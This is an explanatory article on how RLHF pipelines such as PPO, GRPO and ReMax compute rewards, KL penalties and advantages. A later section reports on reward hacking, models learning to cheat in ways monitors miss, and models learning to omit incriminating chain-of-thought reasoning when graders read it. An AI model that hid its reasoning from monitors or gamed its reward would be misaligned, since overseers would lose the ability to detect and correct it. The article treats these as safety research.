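# How RLHF training pipelines work: generation, preparation and training in PPO, Safe-RLHF, ReMax and GRPO

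## What happens in one iteration of RLHF training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which responses are better. People compare responses, a second model learns from their preferences to give responses a numerical score, and reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In RL, a system learns from rewards for its own actions rather than from examples of correct answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success. He now counts it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and RL with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program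 can check the answer.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and any tokens that already follow it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To sample a response, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end token, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step and yields one fixed response. Training software mostly uses the logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

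In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

### Two things called "three stages"

Writers on RLHF use "three stages" to describe both a whole project and a single iteration of a loop inside it. The project sense is older. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by its contractors (about 13,000 training prompts). It then trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of four to nine responses per prompt (33,000 prompts). Finally, it ran RL against that reward model (31,000 prompts). A developer can repeat the reward-model and RL steps using new comparisons of the latest policy's responses,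 but OpenAI took most of its comparisons from the supervised models.

The training loop runs within the RL step of RLHF. In each iteration, the language model generates responses to a batch of prompts (generation), other models score the responses and software turns the scores into training signals (preparation), and an optimiser updates the weights (training). *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides RLHF into supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and RL, and then divides RL into these three stages. From here on, "stage" means a part of the loop.

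OpenAI trained each InstructGPT RL model for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, in batches of 512. That comes to about 500 iterations, and each prompt appeared roughly eight times.

No person takes part in an iteration. The prompts in OpenAI's RL dataset carried no human labels, and the contractors' preferences reached the language model only through the reward model, which had already finished training. For the same reason, the loop works much the same way wherever the reward comes from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses rule-based rewards, from an answer matcher or a code executor, for mathematics and code, and reward models for general conversation. Zhao and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1 as an example of RLHF, while Lambert classifies it under verifiable rewards, but the computation has the same structure either way.

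### The four models

InstructGPT-style training usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. RLHF with PPO needs four models.

The actor is the language model being trained. It generates the responses and is the only one of the four models kept as a product. The critic, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. These predictions serve as a baseline for judging the actor's results. A score of 2 is better than expected if the critic predicted 0 from the beginning of the response, but worse than expected if it predicted 3. PPO trains the critic alongside the actor because the right prediction changes as the actor changes.

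The other two models are frozen, meaning that the RL step uses their outputs but never changes their weights. The reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a score. The reference policy is a copy of the actor, usually from before RL began. Comparing its log-probabilities with the actor's shows how far the actor has drifted, and a penalty on that drift makes the actor less likely to produce strange text that scores highly. DeepSeek did, however, replace the reference policy with the latest actor from time to time, because the actor can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps.

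The four models can differ in size. OpenAI started both the actor and the reference policy from its supervised model. It built the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. Both had 6 billion parameters even when the actor had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable. The critic and reward model can also be larger than the actor. In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention pairing a 7-billion-parameter actor with a critic and reward model of 70 billion each.

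### Three kinds of computation

The division into generation, preparation and training follows HybridFlow, a software framework for running RLHF across many GPUs. HybridFlow describes each RLHF algorithm as a graph of model computations so that one program can express several algorithms. The division comes from systems engineering, and the mathematics of PPO does not require it. It has lasted because the stages put such different loads on the hardware.

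Generation takes many forward passes through the actor. *ReaL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a prefill phase, in which one pass over the whole prompt produces the first new token, and a decoding phase, in which each further token takes another pass. A response of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 passes, which must run one after another because each token depends on the ones before it.

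A single forward pass over a complete response takes much less work than generating it, because every token is already known and the model can process all the positions at once. For a 1,000-token response, one pass of the reference policy gives the log-probability of every token, and one pass of the critic gives a value for each.

Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight, and then an update to the weights. It also takes more memory, because a frozen model stores only its weights, while the actor and the critic must each also store gradients and the optimiser's running statistics.

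Sheng and colleagues gave each model a small set of functions, and nearly everything in an iteration is a call to one of them.

| Stage | Model | Function | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Actor | `generate_sequence` | Token-by-token generation | Responses, with each token's log-probability |
| Preparation | Actor | `compute_log_prob` | One forward pass | Each token's log-probability again (optional in PPO) |
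| Preparation | Critic | `compute_values` | One forward pass | Values |
| Preparation | Reference policy | `compute_ref_log_prob` | One forward pass | Each token's log-probability under the reference |
| Preparation | Reward model | `compute_reward` | One forward pass | A score per response, or per token |
| Preparation | None | `compute_advantage` | Arithmetic | Advantages and returns |
| Training | Actor | `compute_loss` | One forward pass | Loss on ordinary pretraining text (some algorithms only) |
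| Training | Actor | `update_actor` | Forward pass, backward pass, update | New actor weights |
| Training | Critic | `update_critic` | Forward pass, backward pass, update | New critic weights |

An advantage measures how much better a token or response did than expected, and its sign determines whether the optimiser makes that token more or less likely. A return is the estimated total reward from a token onward, and is the critic's training target. Neither is a direct model output. The critic outputs values, and `compute_advantage` combines them with the rewards without running any network. *HetRL* (2025) at one point loosely describes the critic as evaluating advantages.

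Some pipelines differ from the assignments in the table. *G-Core* (2025) notes that developers can replace the scalar reward model with a generative one, which generates its verdict as tokens, perhaps after some reasoning, so scoring becomes a separate generation job. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) points out that when the actor works in an environment, as an agent calling tools does, the sample from the generation stage also contains tokens from the environment.

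### The loop, and what waits for what

In simplified code, one run of PPO looks like this:

```
for prompts in dataset:

    # Stage 1: generation
    responses = actor.generate(prompts)

    # Stage 2: preparation (no weights change)
    log_probs     = actor.forward(prompts, responses)
    ref_log_probs = reference.forward(prompts, responses)
    values        = critic.forward(prompts, responses)
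    scores        = reward_model.forward(prompts, responses)
    advantages, returns = compute_advantages(
        scores, values, log_probs, ref_log_probs)

    # Stage 3: training
    for minibatch in split(everything_above):
        critic.update(minibatch)
        actor.update(minibatch)
```

Other algorithms keep this structure and change a few lines of code. In HybridFlow, PPO takes eight lines. Safe-RLHF, which adds a cost model to score harmfulness and a loss on pretraining text, takes five more. ReMax needs one extra call to the actor's generation function and drops every line that uses the critic. GRPO also has no critic.

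The inner loop updates the actor's weights once per minibatch. OpenAI split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches of 64 and went through them once, so each round of generation was followed by eight updates. Mei and colleagues stress that each update must finish before the next minibatch's forward pass. Gradient accumulation, which is common elsewhere, instead adds up the gradients of several minibatches and changes the weights once. By the eighth minibatch, the actor is seven updates away from the weights that generated the responses, and PPO's loss includes a correction for this difference.

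The code runs from top to bottom, but each computation only has to wait for the results it uses. The arrows in the graph below show these dependencies.

```
prompts --> actor generates responses
                     |
                     +--> actor forward pass -------> log-probs ------+
                     +--> reference forward pass ---> ref log-probs --+
                     +--> critic forward pass ------> values ---------+
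                     +--> reward model pass --------> scores ---------+


|


v


advantages and returns


|           |


v           v


actor update    critic update


|           |


v           v


next generation    next values
```

The four forward passes in the preparation stage all depend on the responses but not on each other, so they can run in any order or in parallel. The same is true of the actor and critic updates. The next round of generation requires the updated actor but not the updated critic, which isn't needed until the next values are computed. The critic could therefore finish training while the actor generates new responses, without changing the results. Mei and colleagues draw their graph across consecutive iterations partly to find overlaps like this.

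Generation and preparation can overlap, even though they appear as separate stages in the code. A response can be scored as soon as it is complete, without waiting for the rest of the batch. DeepSeek used this to run its rule-based checks, which can be slow, at the same time as generation and the forward passes.

The program that generates text quickly is usually separate from the one that does the training, so the trainer has to send the updated actor weights to the generator. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes this transfer as happening after every step so that training stays on-policy, meaning that the actor learns from responses its current version wrote.

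Other sources use different names for the stages of this loop. An early version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists rollout, evaluation and optimization, and puts the log-probabilities in the optimization step, so the boundary between preparation and training is partly a convention. *G-Core* lists four stages because it separates scoring by the reward model from the rest of the preparation. According to *G-Core*, some people use "rollout" for everything before training, whereas *Jet-RL* uses the word for generation alone. "Inference" is the most confusing term, because in *RLHFSpec* (2025) and several other systems papers the inference stage is the round of single forward passes, but an "inference engine" is the program that does the generating.

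### A small example

In a hypothetical example, the actor samples four responses to one prompt. It also generates a greedy response, which only some algorithms need. The reward model scores all five responses.

| Response | How the actor chose its tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three tokens long) | Sampling | 3 |
| 2 | Sampling | 2 |
| 3 | Sampling | 0 |
| 4 | Sampling | −1 |
| Greedy | Most likely token at each step | 2 |

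If the reward model learned from comparisons as InstructGPT's did, the difference between two scores is the predicted log-odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. The gap of 1 between responses 1 and 2 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler picks response 1, and the gap of 4 between responses 1 and 4 corresponds to a 98% chance. These predictions depend only on differences, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. On such a scale, response 3 scores the same as the average demonstration and response 4 scores lower.

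After the forward passes of a PPO iteration, the batch holds ten numbers for response 1: three log-probabilities from the actor, three from the reference policy, three values from the critic, and the score of 3. The score is for the whole response, so PPO uses the critic's values to divide the credit among the three tokens. ReMax has no critic and compares the sampled response's score with that of the greedy response, while GRPO compares the scores of the four sampled responses with one another.

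## What is computed between generating a response and updating the model?

Generation produces a batch of prompts and responses, stored as rows of token IDs. The preparation stage turns each row into a set of rewards, usually one for each token the actor generated. To do this, the software masks the tokens the actor didn't generate, computes the probabilities that the actor and the reference policy assign to the rest, obtains a score for the response, and combines these values. Each algorithm then calculates advantages from the rewards differently.

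### Masks and log-probabilities

GPUs process a batch as a rectangular array, but responses differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Response 1 from the example has three tokens. If the longest response in its batch has five, the row for Response 1 ends with two padding tokens.

The response mask is 1 for every token the actor generated and 0 for the prompt and the padding. Over the five response positions, the mask for response 1 is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The software multiplies per-token numbers by the mask before it sums or averages them. Without the mask, the optimiser would also train the actor to write users' prompts. Text that a tool returns to an agent also gets a 0, because the actor didn't write it. The end token gets a 1, because the actor generates it and has to learn when to stop.

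The software then runs the actor over each complete row. At each position, the actor gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the software keeps only the log-probability of the token that came next. The output at each position predicts the next token, so the log-probability of the first response token comes from the output at the last prompt token. Code that omits this one-position shift pairs every token with the wrong prediction. The generator has usually returned these log-probabilities already, but its values can differ slightly from the trainer's.

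The reference policy processes the same rows in the same way. For a batch of B responses padded to T tokens, the preparation stage produces these arrays:

| Result | Shape | Entries for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response mask | B × T | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Actor log-probabilities | B × T | −0.5, −1.0, −0.2 |
| Reference log-probabilities | B × T | −0.7, −0.9, −0.6 |
| Critic values (PPO and Safe-RLHF) | B × T | One per token |
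| Score | B | 3 |
| Rewards | B × T | −0.02, +0.01, 2.96 |

With 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the actor's log-probabilities come to 512,000 numbers, while the reward model returns only 512.

### From one score to a reward for each token

An InstructGPT-style reward model produces its score at the last token, the only position where its output can depend on the whole text. The software assigns the score to that token and 0 to the others. The last 1 in the mask marks the correct position. In the padded row for response 1, this is the third position, and using the fifth would attach the score to padding. Some reward models instead score each step of a solution, so the last token of every step carries a score.

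The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty fills in the remaining positions. RLHF with PPO trains the actor to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence between the actor and the reference policy, where β is a constant the developer chooses. The KL divergence is a response's log-probability under the actor minus its log-probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses sampled from the actor. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise.

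Computing this average exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe how practical algorithms estimate it from the sampled responses instead. For one response the estimate is simply the difference between two log-probabilities. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the penalty splits into one term per token:

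```
score − β · [log π(response) − log π_ref(response)]

    = score − β · Σ_t (log π_t − log π_ref,t)
```

Here π_t is the probability the actor gives to token t, and π_ref,t is the probability the reference policy gives to it. Charging each token for its own term gives the per-token reward:

```
r_t = (score, if t is the last token; otherwise 0)
      − β · (log π_t − log π_ref,t)
```

With β = 0.1, response 1 works out as follows:

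| Token | Actor | Reference | Difference | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 3 | 2.96 |

The rewards add up to 2.95, which is the score of 3 minus 0.1 times the total difference of 0.5. That difference means the actor is about 1.65 times as likely as the reference policy to write this response.

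Token 2 receives a small bonus because the actor assigns it a lower probability than the reference policy does. Penalties still outweigh bonuses on average, because the actor samples tokens it assigns a higher probability than the reference policy does more often than tokens it assigns a lower one.

β sets an exchange rate between score and drift. At β = 0.1, the actor loses one point of score when it makes a response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy would. At β = 1, it loses a point when the response is only 2.7 times as likely.

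### Three estimates of the same divergence

The difference in log-probabilities is the simplest of three common estimators of the KL divergence, usually called k1, k2 and k3. Writing d for log π_t − log π_ref,t, they are:

```
k1 = d
k2 = d² / 2
k3 = exp(−d) − 1 + d
```

| Token | d | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.070 |

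k1 is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the divergence itself never is. k2 is never negative but is slightly wrong on average. k3, which Shah and colleagues also call the Schulman estimator, after a 2020 note by John Schulman, is right on average and never negative. It adds exp(−d) − 1 to k1. The quantity exp(−d) is the reference policy's probability divided by the actor's, and its average over tokens sampled from the actor is 1, so the addition changes nothing on average while cancelling much of the noise.

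For example, suppose a response is a single token, A or B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the actor gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The true KL divergence is 0.0201. k1 is 0.182 when the actor samples A and −0.223 when it samples B, while k3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B. Both average 0.0201 over the actor's samples, but the individual k3 values are much closer to it. k2 averages 0.0199, slightly below the true value.

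### In the reward or in the loss

The penalty can enter training in two places. PPO-based RLHF includes it in the reward, as above. The software computes the penalty once, during preparation, and treats it as a fixed number, like the score. The advantages are then computed from this reward, so a large penalty on a late token can also discourage the earlier tokens that led to it.

GRPO popularised adding the penalty to the loss instead of to the rewards. The rewards then contain only scores, and the training stage computes the penalty from the current actor's log-probabilities and differentiates it directly. With k3 and β = 0.1, the three tokens of response 1 would add about 0.0019, 0.0005 and 0.0070 to the loss, before any averaging. Both methods require the reference log-probabilities.

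An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient, and the optimiser only uses the gradient. Changing the actor's weights changes the estimate for each response and also changes which responses the actor samples. Automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the first effect, while a penalty in the reward captures only the second. The choice of estimator determines whether omitting the other effect matters.

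The one-token case is small enough to compute exactly. The middle columns below give the average gradient with respect to the actor's logit for A. A logit is the raw number the model outputs before the software converts it into a probability. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the probability of A down, back towards the reference policy's 0.5. The last column lists the results Shah and colleagues report from training language models.

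| Penalty | Gradient when the actor gives A 0.6 | Gradient when the actor gives A 0.99 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.097 | 0.045 | Not applicable |
| k1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.045 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.097 | 0.045 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.445 | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.490 | Stable |

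k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. In the loss, k1 has an average gradient of zero, because the probabilities must always sum to 1 and the pushes on the different tokens cancel. It adds noise without holding the actor anywhere.

k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way. When the actor gives B a probability of only 0.01, k3 is about 45 for B and 0.2 for A. Sampling B therefore brings a huge penalty, the optimiser makes B rarer still, and the actor moves further from the reference policy.

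k3 in the loss pushes the right way but with the wrong strength. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient belongs to the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's tokens instead of the actor's. The two versions nearly agree while the models are close. By the time the actor has almost abandoned B, the forward version pushes back more than ten times as hard.

The training results mostly match this analysis. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several values of β, sampling five responses per prompt. k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested. k1 in the loss destabilised some runs, and the stable ones scored about the same as runs with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's average gradient is zero. Unexpectedly, k3 in the loss trained stably despite its bias, though it still did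 worse than k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training subject, for Qwen, and 16% and 4% higher for Llama.

Shah and colleagues left out k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that using k2 in the loss gives an unbiased gradient when the responses come from the current actor, and describes a hybrid that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. For responses longer than one token, the result depends on how k2 is applied. Applied token by token, k2 gives the right gradient for each token's divergence with the preceding text held fixed, but ignores how an early token changes the divergence later on. Applied to the log-probability of the whole response, k2 also accounts for that effect.

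However, k3 can be unstable when computed from whole-response estimates. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. k3 produced spikes in the gradient, k1 let the policy drift without constraint, and k2 stayed stable. The exponential in k3 probably explains why it was unstable here but stable for Shah and colleagues, who applied it to single tokens. A difference of −0.01 per token is harmless when k3 is computed for each token, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to −10, and k3 for the whole response then includes exp(10), which is about 22,000.

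All these guarantees assume that the current actor generated the responses. After the first minibatch update they hold only approximately, and the approximation gets worse the longer the trainer reuses old responses.

### Training without the penalty

Some developers set β to 0, so the pipeline doesn't need the reference policy. This saves the memory the policy would take up and one forward pass per response. In Shah and colleagues' on-policy experiments, smaller values of β gave better scores, which suggests that the penalty mostly limited the actor's improvement.

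That result is limited in two ways. First, when Shah and colleagues trained on responses from much older versions of the actor, runs without a penalty became unstable, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized them. Second, their rewards came from a program that compared the model's answer with the correct one. The penalty's protection matters more when a learned reward model gives the scores, so success with a β of 0 in mathematics is weak evidence that it would work for training on human preferences.

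### Where the score comes from

The answer checker in those experiments is the simplest kind of scorer. It extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such scorers need no training and very little computation on the GPU.

When no program can check the response, developers use a learned reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* defines graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. A developer can change what a judge rewards by editing its written criteria, whereas a reward model would need new preference data. The rest of the preparation stage is the same for both, as long as the scorer returns a number that the software can place on the last token.

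Developers can also combine scorers. An automated monitor might check for reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and subtract a penalty from the score of any response it flags. If it flagged response 1 and subtracted 5, the response's score would fall from 3 to −2, and its last reward from 2.96 to −2.04.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that monitors make errors, and that a policy trained against a monitor can learn to cheat in ways it doesn't detect. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, GRAFT also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

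### What the grader reads

A reasoning model's response consists of a chain of thought (CoT), in which the model works through the problem, and a final answer. The software can pass both to the grader or only the final answer.

OpenAI recommends that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The rule is part of OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which sets out initial guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should have before continuing a frontier RL run. The guidelines apply to RL training, not deployment.

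The purpose is to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. Developers check it, mostly with automated tools, to catch misbehaviour that the final answer may not reveal. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that if the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts but keep misbehaving.

The actor is still trained on its chain of thought when that text is hidden from the grader. The actor generated those tokens, so the response mask is 1 for them and the KL penalty applies to them. In most pipelines, the answer's score also affects their advantages, so reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers becomes more likely, regardless of how it reads. Hiding the reasoning only prevents the grader from rewarding it for how it reads.

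Developers have found the rule hard to follow consistently. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it.

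Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate one had already exposed a smaller number of episodes in Opus 4.6. A single field in the grader's input can determine whether the code follows the rule, and training runs normally either way, which helps explain why such errors go unnoticed.

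Restricting the grader may not be enough to keep chains of thought informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that RL can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing any of it down. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

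In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose adding a post-training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. The stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to game. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose chains of thought had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor. The method conflicts with a blanket rule against rewarding the chain of thought, but not with OpenAI's narrower concern about graders that judge whether the reasoning looks acceptable.

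## How does PPO turn scores into updates of the actor and the critic?

After scoring, the three tokens of response 1 have rewards of −0.02, 0.01 and 2.96. The last token has nearly all of the reward, but the earlier tokens may have contributed more to the response's quality. PPO combines these rewards with the critic's values to compute an advantage and a return for each token. It uses the advantages to train the actor and the returns to train the critic.

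Both come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE). *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) developed the method and used it to train simulated robots to walk and stand up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) combined it with the PPO loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues) used GAE and the PPO loss to train InstructGPT.

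### From rewards to advantages

Let V_t be the critic's prediction, made just before token t, of the rewards still to come. For response 1 the three values are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. After the last token the value is 0, because no rewards remain. GAE starts from the one-step error:

```
δ_t = r_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t
```

The discount factor γ (gamma) shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1 it has no effect, and the error compares two predictions of the total reward from token t onward. The first is V_t, the critic's prediction before token t. The second is r_t + V_(t+1), the reward for token t plus the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. If the second is higher, the token went better than expected.

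```
δ_1 = −0.02 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.48
δ_2 =  0.01 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.51
δ_3 =  2.96 + 0   − 2.0 = 0.96
```

Only the third error includes the score. The first two come almost entirely from changes in the critic's prediction, which rose by 0.5 after each token.

Using δ_1 alone as the first token's advantage would therefore mean trusting the critic completely. A longer estimate replaces some of the predictions with rewards the actor really received. For token 1, the estimates over one, two and three steps are:

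```
δ_1             = r_1 + V_2 − V_1             = 0.48
δ_1 + δ_2       = r_1 + r_2 + V_3 − V_1       = 0.99
δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 − V_1       = 1.95
```

The intermediate values cancel when the errors are added. The last line contains no prediction except V_1, which serves as the baseline.

GAE takes a weighted average of all these estimates. The estimate over k steps gets the weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, the first two weights are 0.05 and 0.0475. Response 1 ends after three tokens, so the estimates over three or more steps all equal 1.95, and their weights add up to the remaining 0.9025. The average is 0.05 × 0.48 + 0.0475 × 0.99 + 0.9025 × 1.95 = 1.831.

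There is a shorter way to compute it. The error from l tokens later appears in every estimate longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l. With the discount included, the average becomes:

```
A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + ...
    = δ_t + γλ · A_(t+1)
```

The second form lets the software work backwards from the last token:

```
A_3 = 0.96
A_2 = 0.51 + 0.95 × 0.96  = 1.422
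A_1 = 0.48 + 0.95 × 1.422 = 1.831
```

Adding each token's value back to its advantage gives its return.

| Token | Reward | Value | One-step error | Advantage | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.831 | 2.831 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.422 | 2.922 |
| 3 | 2.96 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.960 | 2.960 |

All three advantages are positive, so PPO will make all three tokens more likely. The first token gets the largest push, although its own reward was slightly negative.

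### What gamma and lambda trade off

λ controls how far the advantages depend on the critic. At λ = 0 only the one-step error counts, and at λ = 1 the advantage is the sum of the actual rewards minus the baseline.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.831 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.422 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.96 |

With λ = 1 and no discount, the average gradient is correct even if the critic is badly wrong. This is because V_t depends only on the text before token t, so it is the same whichever token is chosen. But the gradient is noisy, because the advantage of an early token also reflects the random sampling of every later token. A lower λ removes much of that noise but brings in the critic's errors. If the critic had put V_2 at 2.5 instead of 1.5, the advantage of token 1 would rise from 0.48 to 1.48 with λ = 0, by only 0.05 with λ = 0.95, and not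 at all with λ = 1.

γ also reduces noise, by giving less weight to distant rewards. But as Schulman and colleagues point out in the GAE paper, a γ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. The bias would be severe in RLHF, where the score arrives at the end. With γ = 0.99, a score of 3 at the end of a 1,000-token response would be worth about 0.0001 at the first token. Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount. Neither did Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and set λ to 0.95.

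That value is within the 0.9 to 0.99 range that usually worked best in Schulman and colleagues' 2015 robot experiments. Setting λ = 0 gave too much bias and poor results, while on one task, standing up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. The critics were tiny networks with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, so these results are weak evidence of the best value for a language model.

Response length also affects how much the error at the last token counts toward the advantages of early tokens. At λ = 0.95, the weight on a later error halves about every 13.5 tokens. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the last token's error had a weight of at least about 7% in the first token's advantage. Over 1,000 tokens the weight is practically zero, and the score affects early tokens' advantages only through the critic's predictions. This is one reason developers have since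 modified the critic for long reasoning.

### The clipped actor loss

The simplest way to use the advantages is to minimise the average of −A_t · log π_t, where A_t is the advantage of token t and π_t is the actor's probability for that token. This loss is valid for only one step, because the step changes the actor, so the responses no longer come from the model being trained. The PPO paper (Schulman et al.) reports that taking many steps on the same data with this loss often caused destructively large updates.

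PPO corrects for the change with the importance ratio, which divides the token's probability under the current actor by its probability under the old policy, the actor as it was when the training stage began:

```
ratio_t = π_t / π_old,t = exp(log π_t − log π_old,t)
```

The first token of response 1 had a log-probability of −0.5, which is a probability of 0.61. If training has raised the probability to 0.79, the ratio is 1.3. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio weights the token as if the current actor had sampled the responses.

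The ratio alone does not stop the actor from moving too far. As long as the advantage is positive, a higher ratio always gives a lower loss. PPO therefore also computes a second version, with the ratio limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and uses the smaller of the two:

```
actor loss = −mean( min( ratio_t · A_t,
                         clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) )
```

With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table uses the first token's advantage of 1.831, and its negative for comparison.

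| Advantage | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.831 | 1.3 | 2.380 | 2.197 | 2.197 | Zero |
| 1.831 | 0.7 | 1.282 | 1.465 | 1.282 | Raises the probability |
| −1.831 | 1.3 | −2.380 | −2.197 | −2.380 | Lowers the probability |
| −1.831 | 0.7 | −1.282 | −1.465 | −1.465 | Zero |

In the first row, the token was good and the actor has already made it 30% more likely. The smaller number is 1.2 × 1.831, which doesn't depend on the actor's current weights, so the token adds nothing to the gradient. The same happens in the last row, where the actor has already made a bad token 30% less likely.

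In the middle rows, a good token has mistakenly become less likely, or a bad one more likely, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same weights. Clipping alone would set the gradient to zero here too, so the mistake would remain. Taking the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the gradient continues to push the probability back. When the advantage is negative, this push has no limit. At a ratio of 10, the value in the third row would be −18.31.

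A zero gradient does not keep the ratio within the limits, because updates for other tokens can still change it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a range around the old policy that an update must stay within. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, enforced such a range explicitly, which required more complicated second-order computations.

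The limits are also relative to a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.01 stops contributing once its probability passes 0.012, while one that starts above about 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2 because its probability can't exceed 1.

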